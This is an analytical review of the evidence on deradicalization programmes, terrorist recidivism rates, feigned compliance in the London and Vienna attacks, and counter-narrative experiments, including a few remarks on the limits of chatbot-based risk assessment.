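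Webber's team, which included Kruglanski, believes the programme worked by giving people a new source of personal significance. According to the McCain Institute's summary, detainees felt less insignificant after rehabilitation, and this went with lower support for extremism and less nostalgia for their time in the LTTE. Kruglanski's theory predicts this pattern. But the change of belief may have come first, since a detainee who has let go of a lost war may feel better as a result. To find out, researchers would have to raise some detainees' sense of significance while keeping everything else the same. The study also found that people who stayed in touch with other former fighters held more extreme views, which hints that networks matter, though the most committed may have been the keenest to stay in touch.

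A second survey compared 179 people who had been through the programme with 144 Tamils who had never belonged to the LTTE. The former detainees were less extreme (d = 0.64), even after the researchers allowed for age, education, gender, income and marital status. Webber's team took this as a sign that the change had lasted. The evidence for that is indirect, because the survey measured both groups only once and cannot show how much anyone's views had changed. It is also rather surprising that former members of a separatist army were less extreme than people who never joined. The programme may have achieved this, or the former detainees may have been more careful about what they told researchers.

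### Answers given in detention

Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program* attacks both the study and an article in which one of the study's authors, Jocelyn Bélanger, recommended the programme as a model. The critique is advocacy by a Tamil association, but it draws on reports by the United Nations and human rights groups, and several of its objections are serious.

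One objection is that many of the detainees were hardly extremists. After the war, officials in internment camps told people to give themselves up if they had spent "even a day" with the LTTE, and threatened severe consequences for anyone who did not. Many who came forward had been forced to fight or had been involved only in the last days of the war. The government itself judged that only 1,351 detainees had been leaders or had taken an extensive part in operations or attacks. The results may therefore not apply to committed militants, the people governments worry about most.

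The conditions of the survey raise further doubts. Detainees had no access to lawyers and no clear idea of what would earn their release, and centre staff were present while the researchers collected data. They therefore had strong reason to condemn violence, whatever they believed. UN investigators also named eight rehabilitation centres as places where abuses such as torture or sexual violence occurred. *The Treatment of Former Combatants in Post-War Sri Lanka* (Satkunanathan, 2018) describes violations from arrest until after release, based on interviews with people identified as former fighters, their families and lawyers.

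Both groups in the first study were in detention, and if they felt equal pressure to give safe answers, that pressure would not explain the gap between them. But the full programme may have taught its participants more about which answers the staff wanted. Pressure is a bigger problem for the second survey, because many former detainees still had to report to the authorities and accept unannounced visits, while most of the comparison group presumably did not.

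Sangam's article also disputes what happened in the centres and who studied it. In one independent survey, detainees said they had spent most of their time doing work such as clearing jungle, or waiting for the next interrogation. Webber's team said its researchers were not affiliated with the Sri Lankan government. However, a 2013 report lists one co-author, Rohan Gunaratna, as an adviser to the programme, and according to other sources, another co-author, Malkanthi Hettiarachchi, led it. Basra writes that many notable claims of success have not been independently verified, and that Sri Lanka's programme is the one exception. That exception is hard to accept if these accounts are correct.

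The study acknowledged some of its limits and noted that some analysts doubted whether life in the centres was as comfortable as officials suggested, though its critics regard this as a gross understatement. Bélanger later defended the programme more strongly, writing that treating detainees with "dignity and respect" was a key to its success. This does not address the presence of staff during the survey or whether detainees could freely consent to take part.

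Researchers acknowledged that the LTTE's defeat mattered, writing that deradicalization "might be less effective in the face of active extremist organisations". Kruglanski's team had already warned in 2014 that the change might not last, and that this would depend on who influenced people once they went home. Sapan News' *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026) quotes a claim that no graduate has returned to militancy, but the LTTE no longer exists. Staying out of militancy is much harder for a jihadist who leaves prison while their old group is still recruiting.

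The study is therefore fair evidence that education, job training and therapy can do more than recreation and meditation to change the views expressed by ordinary members of a defeated army. It is much weaker evidence about what they privately believed, and almost none about what would happen if the war resumed.

### A voluntary programme in Australia

Australia's Proactive Integrated Support Model (PRISM) avoids one of these problems, because prisoners can choose whether to take part. It began as a pilot in New South Wales for prisoners convicted of terrorism and others whom staff thought at risk of radicalization. Cherney's *Evaluating interventions to disengage extremist offenders* describes a team of allied health staff, such as psychologists, and a religious support officer, who draw up a plan for each client. According to Basra, staff tell prisoners that the aim is disengagement and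 reintegration, and avoid the word "deradicalization", which many prisoners dislike.

Cherney and Belton (2021) evaluated PRISM by coding clients' case notes into numerical ratings of disengagement. Cherney also tested Barrelle's pro-integration model as a way to measure change. Unlike a single questionnaire, case notes can record changes in the same person over months, such as repairing relations with a parent or ceasing to defend violence. But the notes contain only what staff noticed and thought worth recording, and staff naturally hope their clients are improving.

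In *The Evaluation of Case-managed Programs Targeting Individuals at Risk of Radicalisation*, Cherney and Belton used a similar method to evaluate two programmes run by Australian police. They rated each client's change on a five-point scale and found that clients who engaged more with the programme also changed more. Without a control group, there is no way to tell whether the help worked or whether people who already wanted to change came to more meetings.

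Offenders who choose to join PRISM can still be under some pressure. NSW Government's *About the program* lists as one reason to take part that offenders can show they are not a continuing risk. The same page says that PRISM should be clearly separated from law enforcement, and that high-security custody and a lack of access to family can limit the programme's effect.

A review published by Australia's Department of Home Affairs cites several authors who concluded that a programme's content matters more than whether attendance is compulsory. Effective programmes tended to include cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change habits of thought and behaviour, and a good relationship with the therapist. Voluntary programmes are still preferable for evaluation, because people who can leave without penalty have less reason to tell staff what they want to hear.

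### Which parts of a programme seem to help

Education and job training, combined with psychological support, have the best evidence. They made up most of the difference between the full and minimal programmes in Sri Lanka, and they did better than other approaches in Hassan's review. They also fit Kruglanski's theory, provided the training leads to something the person can be proud of. Prisoners want them too. In a study of 43 members of Jemaah Islamiyah in Indonesia, summarised by Basra, 86 per cent said they needed entrepreneurial skills from rehabilitation. However, programmes nearly always combine these elements with others, and no evaluation has isolated the effect of any one of them.

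Individual support from someone the person trusts comes second. Kolbe's study of home visits, the interviews and the research on how to run casework all offer some support for this. Basra also describes a British study of police interviews with 75 terrorism suspects, which examined motivational interviewing, a technique for talking to people who are unsure about changing or resist it. Suspects engaged more and disclosed more when interviewers listened, summarised what they had heard and explored resistance without arguing. Accusations and forceful confrontation with evidence had a "profoundly negative" effect on engagement. The study did not measure whether the suspects' beliefs changed, but its findings are relevant to the design of chatbots meant to debate extremists.

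Family involvement is promising but largely untested. In Adana, Turkey, organisers approached the families of 424 imprisoned militants, and 408 of them engaged with the programme, though some may have feared that refusing would harm their relative. This shows only that families can be persuaded to take part, and some families contribute to the problem. Australian and American programmes both found that relatives help only where they can offer a stable home.

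The evidence for religious and ideological argument is weaker on average, and its results seem to depend heavily on who does the arguing. The leaders of Egypt's Islamic Group renounced violence in 1997 and then toured the prisons to persuade their followers to do the same, debating with them for fifteen days at a time with no security officials in the room. Most members appear to have followed their leaders, but the state also stopped torture and executions and allowed better family visits, so the debates may not have been the only cause.

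In 2013, three prominent clerics from the Middle East gave a three-hour course to imprisoned Indonesian jihadists. The prison service called it a success, but researchers who interviewed the prisoners found no apparent effect. In Malaysia, some detainees knew more theology than the clerics sent to correct them. Of the Indonesian prisoners who wanted business skills, 95 per cent said that a programme's facilitators must know their religion. Religious discussion may therefore be worth including for those who want it, as long as the teacher is good enough.

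Another Indonesian team tried to train ways of thinking instead of correcting doctrine. Over two days, prisoners used role play to practise considering alternatives and wrote stories to help them express emotions. Those who scored high on both skills were more likely to support democratic civic life. But the researchers had no control group and took no measurements before the workshops, so these prisoners may already have been more flexible and democratic.

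It is not clear how long or intensive a programme needs to be. The French programme PAIRS offers three, ten or twenty hours of supervision a week, Saudi Arabia extended its course from six weeks to twelve, and Sri Lanka's lasted two years. Basra found no conclusive evidence for any minimum. One French practitioner said that intense supervision was necessary for some people but "infantilising, invasive, and counterproductive" for others.

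The evidence is weakest on whether any change lasts. None of these evaluations followed the same people and a comparison group for years after release. The better of the two Sri Lankan comparisons stopped after one year, while the participants were still in detention.

Basra argues that randomized trials are impossible in counter-terrorism, but a prison could run one if a carpentry course had more applicants than places. The prison could draw lots for the places, and independent researchers could interview both groups again several years after release. The prisoners who missed out would still receive the rest of the programme, so the comparison would show what job training adds. Basra is right about double-blind trials, in which neither staff nor participants know who is getting the treatment, because prisoners would know whether they were taking the course.

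## Reoffending records and feigned change

Governments usually judge deradicalization programmes by how few of their graduates reoffend. Conviction records are harder for prisoners to fake than answers to a questionnaire about their beliefs. However, so few convicted terrorists reoffend, with or without a programme, that a low reoffending rate among graduates is little evidence that the programme worked.

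### How often convicted terrorists reoffend

*The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) tracked 629 people prosecuted for terrorism-related offences in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Twenty of them, about 3 per cent, reoffended, which Hodwitz defined as any crime or parole violation that brought in the justice system. Nine reoffended in prison, and 11 of the 354 who had returned to the community reoffended there. The offences after release included domestic violence, minor theft, forgery and driving without a licence, and none was clearly terrorist. The one doubtful case was a people smuggler who went back to smuggling for profit and whose earlier customers had included members of Hezbollah.

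By comparison, police rearrested 68 per cent of a sample of ordinary American prisoners within three years of release. Hodwitz's figure probably misses some minor crimes, because the study relied on court records, media reports and existing databases. One woman had stolen groceries years earlier, but the theft became known only when her municipality put its records online. Partly because of such late discoveries, the reoffending rate after release rose from 1.6 per cent in 2018 to 3.1 per cent in 2020.

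Vande Velde and Mine (2026) had access to the national criminal record for *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium*, a study of 407 people convicted of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. Ten of them (2.5 per cent) had a new terrorism conviction, and 76 (18.7 per cent) had a new conviction of any kind. About half of the first new offences were traffic violations, so the gap between 18.7 per cent in Belgium and 3 per cent in the United States may largely reflect which offences each study could detect.

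The Belgian figures are lower bounds. A new offence enters the record only after a conviction, which can take years, and none of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later had yet been reconvicted. The researchers also counted time from conviction, not release, so some of the 407 spent much of the period in prison. Leaders of terrorist groups had a lower risk of reconviction than people who had only given material help, probably because leaders receive longer sentences and so spent more of the period in prison. In an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2020, the reconviction rates were only 1.1 per cent for terrorism and 9.9 per cent for any offence.

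Vande Velde and Mine report that the rate of terrorist reoffending is usually 1 to 5 per cent. Hodwitz collected similar British figures. Courts reconvicted six of 196 released extremists of terrorism-related offences between 2013 and 2019. Within 13 years, police in Northern Ireland had rearrested 5 per cent of the 453 prisoners released in 1998, although those prisoners went home after a peace agreement.

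### Convicts who attack and attackers with convictions

*Doing it again* (Hacker and Pisoiu, 2024) examined 105 jihadist attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022. Of the 133 attackers, 12 (9 per cent) already had a terrorism conviction. This is the share of attackers who had a conviction, not a recidivism rate, which is the share of convicts who offend again. To calculate a recidivism rate, researchers would need to know how many convicted jihadists were free to attack during those years. The rate would be 0.6 per cent if there were 2,000 and 2.4 per cent if there were 500.

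The 11 attacks that involved a convicted terrorist killed 13.8 people on average. Attacks involving people with ordinary criminal records killed 3.3, and those by people with no record killed 2.3. Hacker and Pisoiu take this as a sign that convicted terrorists are more professional. But the Paris attacks of November 2015 killed 130 people, about six in seven of the deaths in the first group. The other ten attacks killed about two people each, so the typical attack involving a convicted terrorist was no deadlier than attacks in the other two groups.

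### Why re-engagement figures are higher

Some studies count re-engagement, meaning a return to terrorist activity, with or without a conviction. In a Belgian dataset that Hacker and Pisoiu cite, 2.3 per cent had a second terrorism conviction, but 4.8 per cent had re-engaged. They also cite re-engagement rates of 9.7 per cent for Spain and 16 per cent for France. According to Hodwitz, the US government had confirmed by 2019 that about 17 per cent of 729 men released from Guantanamo had re-engaged, and the figure was about 30 per cent including suspected cases.

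These figures are higher mainly because it takes less proof to include someone in them. They include people who fought abroad or whom the authorities never prosecuted, but some of the suspicions will be wrong. Whether the old group still exists also matters, as in Sri Lanka.

*Why they leave* reports the highest figure, finding that about 65 per cent of people returned to terrorism after imprisonment or another formal sanction. The figure comes from autobiographies, whose writers tend to have had long careers in terrorism with more chances to leave and return, so it can't be applied to everyone who leaves prison.

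The best estimate is probably that a few per cent of people convicted of terrorist offences in Western Europe or the United States commit another one that the authorities detect. Counting undetected re-engagement might double that figure.

### Why almost any programme can claim success

Koehler (2017) notes in *Preventing Violent Radicalisation* that programmes in Saudi Arabia and Singapore have claimed success rates of 90 to 100 per cent. But if 97 of every 100 prisoners would not have reoffended anyway, a programme with no effect would still have a 97 per cent success rate. The American figures come close to showing this because, according to Hodwitz, convicted extremists in American prisons had no deradicalization programme. Long sentences and years of supervision after release may have kept their reoffending rate low instead.

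The French programme PAIRS is a more careful example. Marc Hecker's study for the research institute IFRI, excerpted in EU Bulletin, found no terrorist reoffending among 64 convicted terrorists who took part. Suppose that PAIRS had no effect and that each of them had a 2.5 per cent chance of a new terrorism conviction, as in Belgium. The chance that none of the 64 would have one is

0.975⁶⁴ ≈ 0.20,

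or one in five. In reality it was probably higher, because PAIRS had been running for only about two years and there had been little time for anyone to reoffend. Hecker also reports participants who credit the programme with their progress, which is useful evidence of a different kind, but the zero adds little to it.

The public tends to make the opposite mistake and treat one attack as proof that a programme has failed. As Hecker's study went to press, a man wounded two police officers with a knife in Bollène, in southern France. He appeared to be a voluntary PAIRS participant who had earlier been sentenced for an ordinary crime, so he was not one of the 64. A single attack like this is weak evidence that a programme has failed, for the same reason that an absence of attacks is weak evidence that it works.

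### How many people a trial would need

Comparing graduates with a randomly chosen control group would solve this problem if the groups were large enough. Suppose 3 per cent of prisoners reoffend without a programme and the programme halves this to 1.5 per cent. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect where there is none, and want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

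n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the reoffending rate without the programme and p₂ the rate with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent threshold and the 80 per cent chance. Filling in the rates gives

- p₁(1 − p₁) = 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291
- p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.0148
- (p₁ − p₂)² = 0.015² = 0.000225
- n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000225 ≈ 1,530.

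The trial would need about 3,060 people in all, and its result would still depend on roughly 46 reoffenders in one group and 23 in the other. Belgium convicted only 657 people of terrorism-related offences between 2006 and 2024, so several countries would have to run the same programme and pool their results.

The trial could be much smaller if it measured a more common outcome. If the programme halved the Belgian rate for offences of any kind, from 18.7 to 9.35 per cent, about 210 people in each group would be enough. But since half of the first new offences were traffic violations, such a trial might mostly measure the programme's effect on those.

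Questionnaires are more practical still, because researchers need only about 100 people in each group to detect an effect of d = 0.40, the size found in the Sri Lankan study. This is a good reason to measure attitudes, but people can still lie about them.

### London and Vienna

Feigned compliance means pretending to have changed in order to gain release, benefits or less supervision. Two attackers who had seemed to comply with their programmes killed six people in London and Vienna. Official inquiries examined both cases.

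Usman Khan went to prison for planning a militant training camp in Kashmir and was released in December 2018. The *Regulation 28 Report on Action to Prevent Future Deaths* (2021), by the judge who acted as coroner at the London inquests, describes how much the authorities knew by then. In April 2018, a prison psychologist had concluded that Khan was still strongly committed to extremism and at high risk of returning to it. Shortly before his release, intelligence indicated that he intended to carry out an attack. During his last year in prison, Khan had also taken courses with Learning Together, a scheme in which Cambridge University students study alongside prisoners.

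After his release, Khan wore a GPS tag, saw his probation officer regularly and kept away from old associates. The Home Office's disengagement programme gave him mentors. The security service MI5 and the police monitored him for months without detecting significant suspicious activity. In November 2019, he travelled alone to a Learning Together event at Fishmongers' Hall in London, carrying knives and wearing a fake suicide vest. He killed Jack Merritt, who worked for Learning Together, and Saskia Jones, a former Cambridge student who was interested in it.

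Khan had recorded a thank-you message for the scheme that March. The inquest jury found that his "poster boy" image had created a "blind spot" to the risk he posed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Fishmongers’ Hall terror attack victims unlawfully killed, inquest jury rules*. The BBC's *Could Fishmongers' Hall attacker Usman Khan have been stopped?* reports that some people who dealt with him directly did not know everything that counter-terrorism experts feared.

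The intelligence suggests that Khan was pretending from the start. But his life got worse after his release. He applied for jobs without success, his mentoring ended abruptly, and after moving into a flat in September 2019 he spent much of his time alone with video games and DVDs. He may instead have gone along with supervision half-sincerely for a while and then given up. The coroner, who raised 22 concerns, still stressed that programmes such as Learning Together were valuable and should continue.

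The Vienna attacker had received a 22-month sentence in April 2019 and left prison on probation that December, according to Die Presse's *Der harte Kampf gegen die Propaganda der Jihadisten* (2020). As a condition of his release, he had to attend sessions with DERAD, an association that works with extremist offenders. An official commission found that he did so, cooperated with his probation officer and behaved unremarkably at the meetings, according to a ministerial answer published by the Austrian Parliament. In November 2020, he killed four people in the city centre. Hacker and Pisoiu write that other convicted terrorists had used their networks to help obtain the guns.

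Austria's interior minister said the gunman had "managed to fool" the deradicalization programme. DERAD's co-founder, Moussa Al-Hassan Diaw, told Die Presse that released offenders still under supervision always pose some risk, because otherwise the courts would have lifted their conditions early. Attending the sessions therefore never proved that the gunman had changed. According to Kontrast.at, an outlet owned by a political party, the commission found that the police and justice authorities together had enough information about him but had failed to share it.

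These cases show that compliance can hide an intention to kill, but not how often it does, because inquests don't examine graduates whose compliance was sincere. Of the 12 attackers with terrorism convictions in Hacker and Pisoiu's data, 11 were known to the authorities as potential threats, and five of those were reportedly under surveillance. The attackers may have been good at hiding their plans, or the authorities may just watch convicted terrorists more closely. We can't tell which without figures for the attacks that surveillance prevented.

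### Judging change from what a person types

Champion warns that participants may say what institutions expect to hear, and argues that it takes a person to spot this. But in London and Vienna, trained people met the attackers face to face and did not foresee the attacks. The most telling warnings about Khan, the London attacker, came from a psychologist's assessment and from intelligence, not from how he behaved with his supervisors.

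A system that relies only on typed messages has even less evidence. It has no access to information about the user's visitors or purchases, and it may not have prison officers' reports. Over several months it might detect contradictions that a busy caseworker would miss. But a user who wants a good risk score, like those Aldous sends to caseworkers, can take time over each answer or ask another chatbot to write it.

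Even an accurate system would raise many false alarms, because reoffending is rare. Suppose it assesses 1,000 people, of whom 30 will reoffend. If it flags 80 per cent of those 30 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 970, it will flag 24 future reoffenders and 97 people who would not have reoffended. About four out of five flags would be wrong, and the system would miss six reoffenders. Checking whether a real system was even this accurate would require following a very large number of people for years.

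Reassuring and alarming messages also deserve different weight. A person under supervision has a motive to renounce violence whether or not they mean it, but little to gain from inventing a plan to attack someone. A human should therefore check any threat promptly, even though some threats will be anger or bad jokes. A good score should not be enough to relax supervision without supporting evidence from outside the conversation.

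It would also help to keep the chatbot's conversations out of decisions about release and supervision, except for any threats of violence. Users would then have less reason to pretend they had changed, and the conversations might do them more good.

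## Experiments with messages that challenge extremist views

Experiments on counter-narratives, messages that try to contradict or discredit extremist propaganda, tend to be better designed than evaluations of deradicalization programmes. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a message, whereas hardly any programme has allowed random assignment. People answering an anonymous survey also have far less reason to fake a change of views than prisoners seeking release. The weakness of these experiments is that most participants are students or members of online survey panels, and few if any are extremists.

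### What counter-narratives change

*Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) is a Campbell Collaboration review of 19 studies, 12 of them randomized. In the 11 randomized studies the reviewers could pool, people who received a counter-narrative scored lower on risk factors for radicalization (d = 0.38, 95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.52).

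The risk factors were mostly forms of prejudice, such as fear or dislike of another group. In one experiment, Israelis read stories about Poles who had helped Jews during the Second World War and heard a talk by one of them. In another, white Americans read a newspaper article that portrayed African Americans as gentle and successful in business. Such studies are useful, but many people dislike another group without supporting violence against it.

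Only three of the studies measured outcomes more closely related to violence, and none found an effect. One measured Americans' support for US military action in Muslim countries, and the other two measured agreement with statements from far-right and Islamist propaganda. Even these outcomes are opinions rather than plans to hurt anyone, and Carthy and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such messages make violence less likely.

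Film and television clips of helpful Muslim characters made viewers more willing to have contact with Muslims, but also raised their scores for "social stigma" by 1.68 standard deviations. This large increase may not mean the clips backfired, because the stigma questions included whether most people would think less of a Muslim. Viewers who warmed to Muslims may have become more aware of other people's prejudice.

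The review does not show which technique works best. Stories about admirable members of the disliked group reduced the risk factors by 0.40, and alternative accounts of a conflict reduced them by 0.39. Inoculation, which warns people that propaganda is coming and gives them counter-arguments in advance, had a larger effect (0.57), but that figure comes from a single study. Because inoculation has to come before the propaganda, it does little for people who already believe the propaganda.

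### Nine messages about Islamic State

Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, tested messages about a real terrorist group. They randomly assigned 886 American Muslims from an online survey panel to ten groups. One group read a neutral passage about political systems. The other nine read a short text condemning Islamic State (ISIS), which the researchers attributed to the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector. The text used one of three arguments:

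- a social argument about the suffering that the group had inflicted on civilians
- a political argument that its members were power-hungry liars who preyed on lonely people
- a religious argument that quoted a verse of the Qur'an against killing.

Participants then rated their agreement with five statements, such as "I would consider joining this group", on a scale from 1 to 7. Taken together, the messages lowered support slightly. Only two of the nine clearly did better than the neutral passage. The political argument from the defector lowered support by 0.79 points, and the social argument from the imam lowered it by 0.49. The religious argument had no significant effect overall. This fits the interviews, in which people who had left complained about their leaders more often than about doctrine.

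The results were worse for people with a strong need for closure, a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Earlier research had linked this trait to support for suicide bombing and armed struggle among prisoners from ISIS and the Tamil Tigers. For five of the nine messages, support for ISIS rose with need for closure among people who had read the message, but not among those who had read the neutral passage. This happened with the three religious messages and the social messages from the defector and the imam, but with none of the political messages. Bélanger and colleagues call this a boomerang effect and attribute it to reactance.

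There are reasons to be cautious about the boomerang effect. The follow-up tests compare people with more and less need for closure within each group. Evidence of a boomerang would be that people with a strong need for closure supported ISIS more after reading the message than similar people who had not read it. The same statistical pattern can appear when a message persuades people with a weak need for closure and has no effect on those with a strong one. All nine comparisons also share one control group of about 89 people, in which those with a stronger need for closure supported ISIS slightly less. If that was due to chance, it pushed all nine results in the same direction.

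The sample was odd too. About half the participants had a postgraduate degree, better-educated participants supported ISIS more, and average support was 3.03 out of 7, which seems implausibly high. Some panel members may have clicked through the statements without reading them. The two questions about need for closure asked whether people liked a structured life and disliked unpredictable situations. Many people who would never join a terrorist group would say yes to both.

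Bélanger and colleagues advise governments and charities in one passage to give up counter-narratives, and in another to use them only after careful consideration. The milder advice fits the evidence better. The researchers also suggest that one-to-one conversation might be safer than broadcasting, because it keeps a message away from people it might provoke.

### Reactance and four kinds of backlash

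Reactance is people's resistance to what they see as an attempt to limit their freedom to think or choose. To restore that freedom, they may embrace the forbidden view, argue back or criticize the speaker. Bélanger's team expected reactance to be strongest in people who most need certainty, but did not measure reactance in the experiment.

*A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) describes a study by Bélanger in which one group that saw a campaign reported less reactance than the control group, and another reported more. Viewers agreed with the campaign's messages more than the control group did, but their agreement was not significantly linked to their views on extremism.

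Researchers most often discuss backlash in which a message strengthens the belief it challenges, but a message can also backfire by making the audience trust its source less, even if the belief stays the same. Treacy and colleagues reviewed 30 reports on 25 real campaigns, and viewers of several campaigns expressed anger at the sponsors or suspicion of them. Say No to Terror, a Middle Eastern campaign whose backers hid their identity, inspired many parody videos.

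People may also avoid further contact. Researchers can easily miss this, because someone who has blocked the sender is unlikely to fill in a follow-up survey. A person who was slightly open to help may then refuse the next offer, even from somebody better placed to give it.

Anger can also spread through the wider group. Of the 25 campaigns, 21 targeted only Islamist extremism, and some viewers dismissed them as anti-Islamic propaganda or accused them of confusing Islam with terrorism. People who have never supported terrorism may reasonably feel insulted by such a campaign. An experiment that measures only its participants' beliefs would not detect the effect on their friends and relatives.

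### Does correction make beliefs stronger?

The idea that corrections often backfire became popular after 2010, when the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported an experiment on the Iraq war. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that reliably backfired. All four researchers then worked together to test corrections of false claims by Donald Trump, which made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him.

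Factual corrections therefore seem to rarely backfire among the general public. But these experiments recruited ordinary Americans and did not seek out members or supporters of violent groups. A few may have taken part by chance, though too few to affect the averages.

Committed extremists might well react differently. A conservative loses very little by accepting a correction about Iraq, whereas Kruglanski's theory predicts that militants would resist strongly. But they could resist a correction without becoming more convinced of their original belief, and hardly any experiments have tested whether their belief strengthens or stays the same. The ISIS study came closest, but it tested moral condemnation more than factual correction.

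How a message is delivered may also matter. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *How feasible is a counter narrative in preventing radicalisation* describes an experiment in which a generic counter-narrative made things worse in some cases, depending on how inclined people were to reflect. Approaches that engaged people and left them some autonomy were more promising, as reactance theory would predict.

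The Trump result is probably the more important warning for anyone who wants to argue with extremists. An extremist may accept that a massacre never happened and remain just as loyal to the movement that spread the story. This would look like a success in a study that measured only belief in the massacre.

### A lecture at a Pakistani university

The most impressive result for correcting beliefs comes from the Pakistani lecture trial, the only randomized study among the nine evaluations that Jugl's team found. In *Identifying and Changing the Normative Beliefs About Aggression*, Amjad and Wood (2009) first asked 144 students how acceptable they found acts such as threatening Jews or damaging their property. Over the next three days, classmates secretly working with the researchers handed out a student union form. It invited students to join a book club and a "Muslim youth force" that would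 fight enemies of Islam such as Jews.

Seventeen students joined the force immediately, 67 asked for more information and 60 refused. Each extra point on the five-point scale of approval for aggression multiplied the odds of joining rather than refusing by about seven.

For the main experiment, Amjad and Wood randomly assigned 92 other students to one of two talks. The control group heard about cognitive behavioural therapy. The other group heard a British Pakistani psychologist give a 100-minute talk about the persecution of Jews, the Prophet Muhammad's kindness towards them and the shared heritage of the two religions, followed by a long and lively debate. Average approval of aggression fell from 3.22 to 2.49 in this group and only from 3.11 to 3.00 in the control group, so the two groups ended up 0.81 standard deviations apart.

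Then the classmates came round with their forms. Amjad and Wood write that students who had missed the lecture on Jews were 16.57 times more likely to join, but this overstates the result. Their table gives an odds ratio of 15.41, and an odds ratio this large is very different from a ratio of probabilities. Suppose that 10 per cent of the lecture group joined, leaving out students who only asked for more information. The odds of joining would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 15.41 gives

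15.41 × 1/9 ≈ 1.71, or a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 63 per cent.

The control students would then be about six times as likely to join, which is still a very large effect but a very uncertain one. Only 15 students joined across both groups, and the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 3.4 to 70.

Unlike most other trials, this one measured something close to real behaviour. Students could have answered the questionnaire to please the lecturer, but none reported suspecting that the form was connected to the talk. A change in beliefs about aggression statistically accounted for much of the effect on joining.

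However, the follow-up lasted three days at most, and ticking a box is a small commitment. Amjad and Wood conclude from the size of the effect that the students did not hold their beliefs very strongly. They add that weak beliefs may be enough to make someone join an extremist group, which may then strengthen those beliefs and make it hard to leave. If so, that is a good reason to correct prejudice early.

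A largely religious lecture worked in Pakistan, although a verse from the Qur'an did not work in the American study. The Pakistani students spent more than an hour with a speaker from a similar background and could argue back. The lecture also told them about Jews, whom many of them may have known little about, and did not tell them what a good Muslim must think. Any of these differences might explain the result, and nobody has tested them separately.

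### Advertisements for people who search for propaganda

Most online campaigns have measured much less than Amjad and Wood did. Speckhard, Shajkovci and colleagues (2017) showed counter-narrative videos to the owners of 77 Albanian Facebook accounts that had endorsed or promoted ISIS. They reached the right audience, which is rare, but they mainly measured engagement with the videos, and they concede that any effect is hard to establish.

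Moonshot's *The Redirect* describes the Redirect Method, in which someone who looks for harmful content on a search engine sees an advertisement that leads to material challenging it, such as existing videos by other people. Moonshot, a company that works against online harms, piloted the method with Google's Jigsaw unit. The Radicalisation Awareness Network (2023), a European network of practitioners, reports that Moonshot has since used it in more than 39 countries.

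An American version of the Redirect Method targeted searches that suggested a wish to join a violent movement, commit an extremist act or consume propaganda. Its leaders, Greer and Ramalingam, write that they excluded searches that suggested only curiosity or research. *“Redirect Method” Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism*, published by the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, gives the results for white supremacist searches. The campaign's content appeared 179,684 times and its advertisements drew 4,295 clicks, a rate of about 2.4 per cent.

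These figures show that advertisers can put an alternative in front of people who are looking for propaganda, but not what happened after they clicked. Someone may have watched for ten seconds and returned to the original search, or may have been a student researching an essay. RAND evaluated an earlier version of the method and called for future tests to look for clear changes in beliefs and behaviour, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?*

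A search company could run such a test fairly easily by showing the advertisement to a random half of the people who typed the chosen phrases, then comparing how often each half searched for propaganda over the following months. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* (Saltman, Kooti and Vockery, 2023) describes a similar comparison on Facebook, which tested for changes in behaviour among users who engaged with Islamist extremist content.

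### Private messages to extremists on Facebook

Former extremists had tried to talk to extremists online before, but ISD (2016) describes the evidence from those attempts as anecdotal at best. After a small pilot, ISD organised a larger trial with money from Facebook. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes the trial in detail.

Researchers began with more than 42,000 Facebook users who had commented on pages linked to far-right or Islamist extremism. Software picked out those who used violent or dehumanizing language, and staff then checked 1,600 profiles by hand and selected 814. Counsellors, former extremists and survivors of attacks sent private messages to 569 of them.

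| Stage | People | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 569 | 100% |
| Replied | 112 | 20% |
| Had a conversation of at least five messages | 76 | 13% |
| Showed signs of a possible benefit | 8 | 1.4% |

A reply rate of 20 per cent is good for unsolicited messages from strangers. Some people who did not reply may never have seen the messages, which went to a secondary inbox that older users may never have opened. Users aged 18 to 30 were more than four times as likely to reply as those over 60.

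The evidence that the conversations changed people is much weaker. The eight hopeful cases included people who said the conversation had affected their views, admitted that their posts could hurt others, or asked to continue by phone or in person. Two in five of those who suggested they might have changed their minds stopped posting extremist content on their own pages, but they may have continued in private. Davey and colleagues acknowledge that apologies can be insincere, that it is hard to say what caused any change, and that they cannot tell whether the messages hardened anyone's views.

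ISD never contacted about 245 of the people it had selected, because it did not have enough staff. If it had chosen at random whom to leave out, it could have learned more with little extra effort by comparing their later public posts with those of the people it did contact.

The trial offers some hints about how to start such a conversation. The most productive staff member asked people to explain what they were sharing and then offered a mild opposing thought. More forceful arguments also got replies, but those conversations were less likely to show signs of change. Bland openings about hobbies did worse than either. Conversations that mentioned extremism were more likely to continue, and all eight hopeful cases dealt with it directly.

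Response speed seemed to matter too. The staff member who answered fastest kept more than 80 per cent of conversations going, and one ran to over 500 exchanges. But ISD did not assign people to fast or slow correspondents at random, so this person may just have been better at the work.

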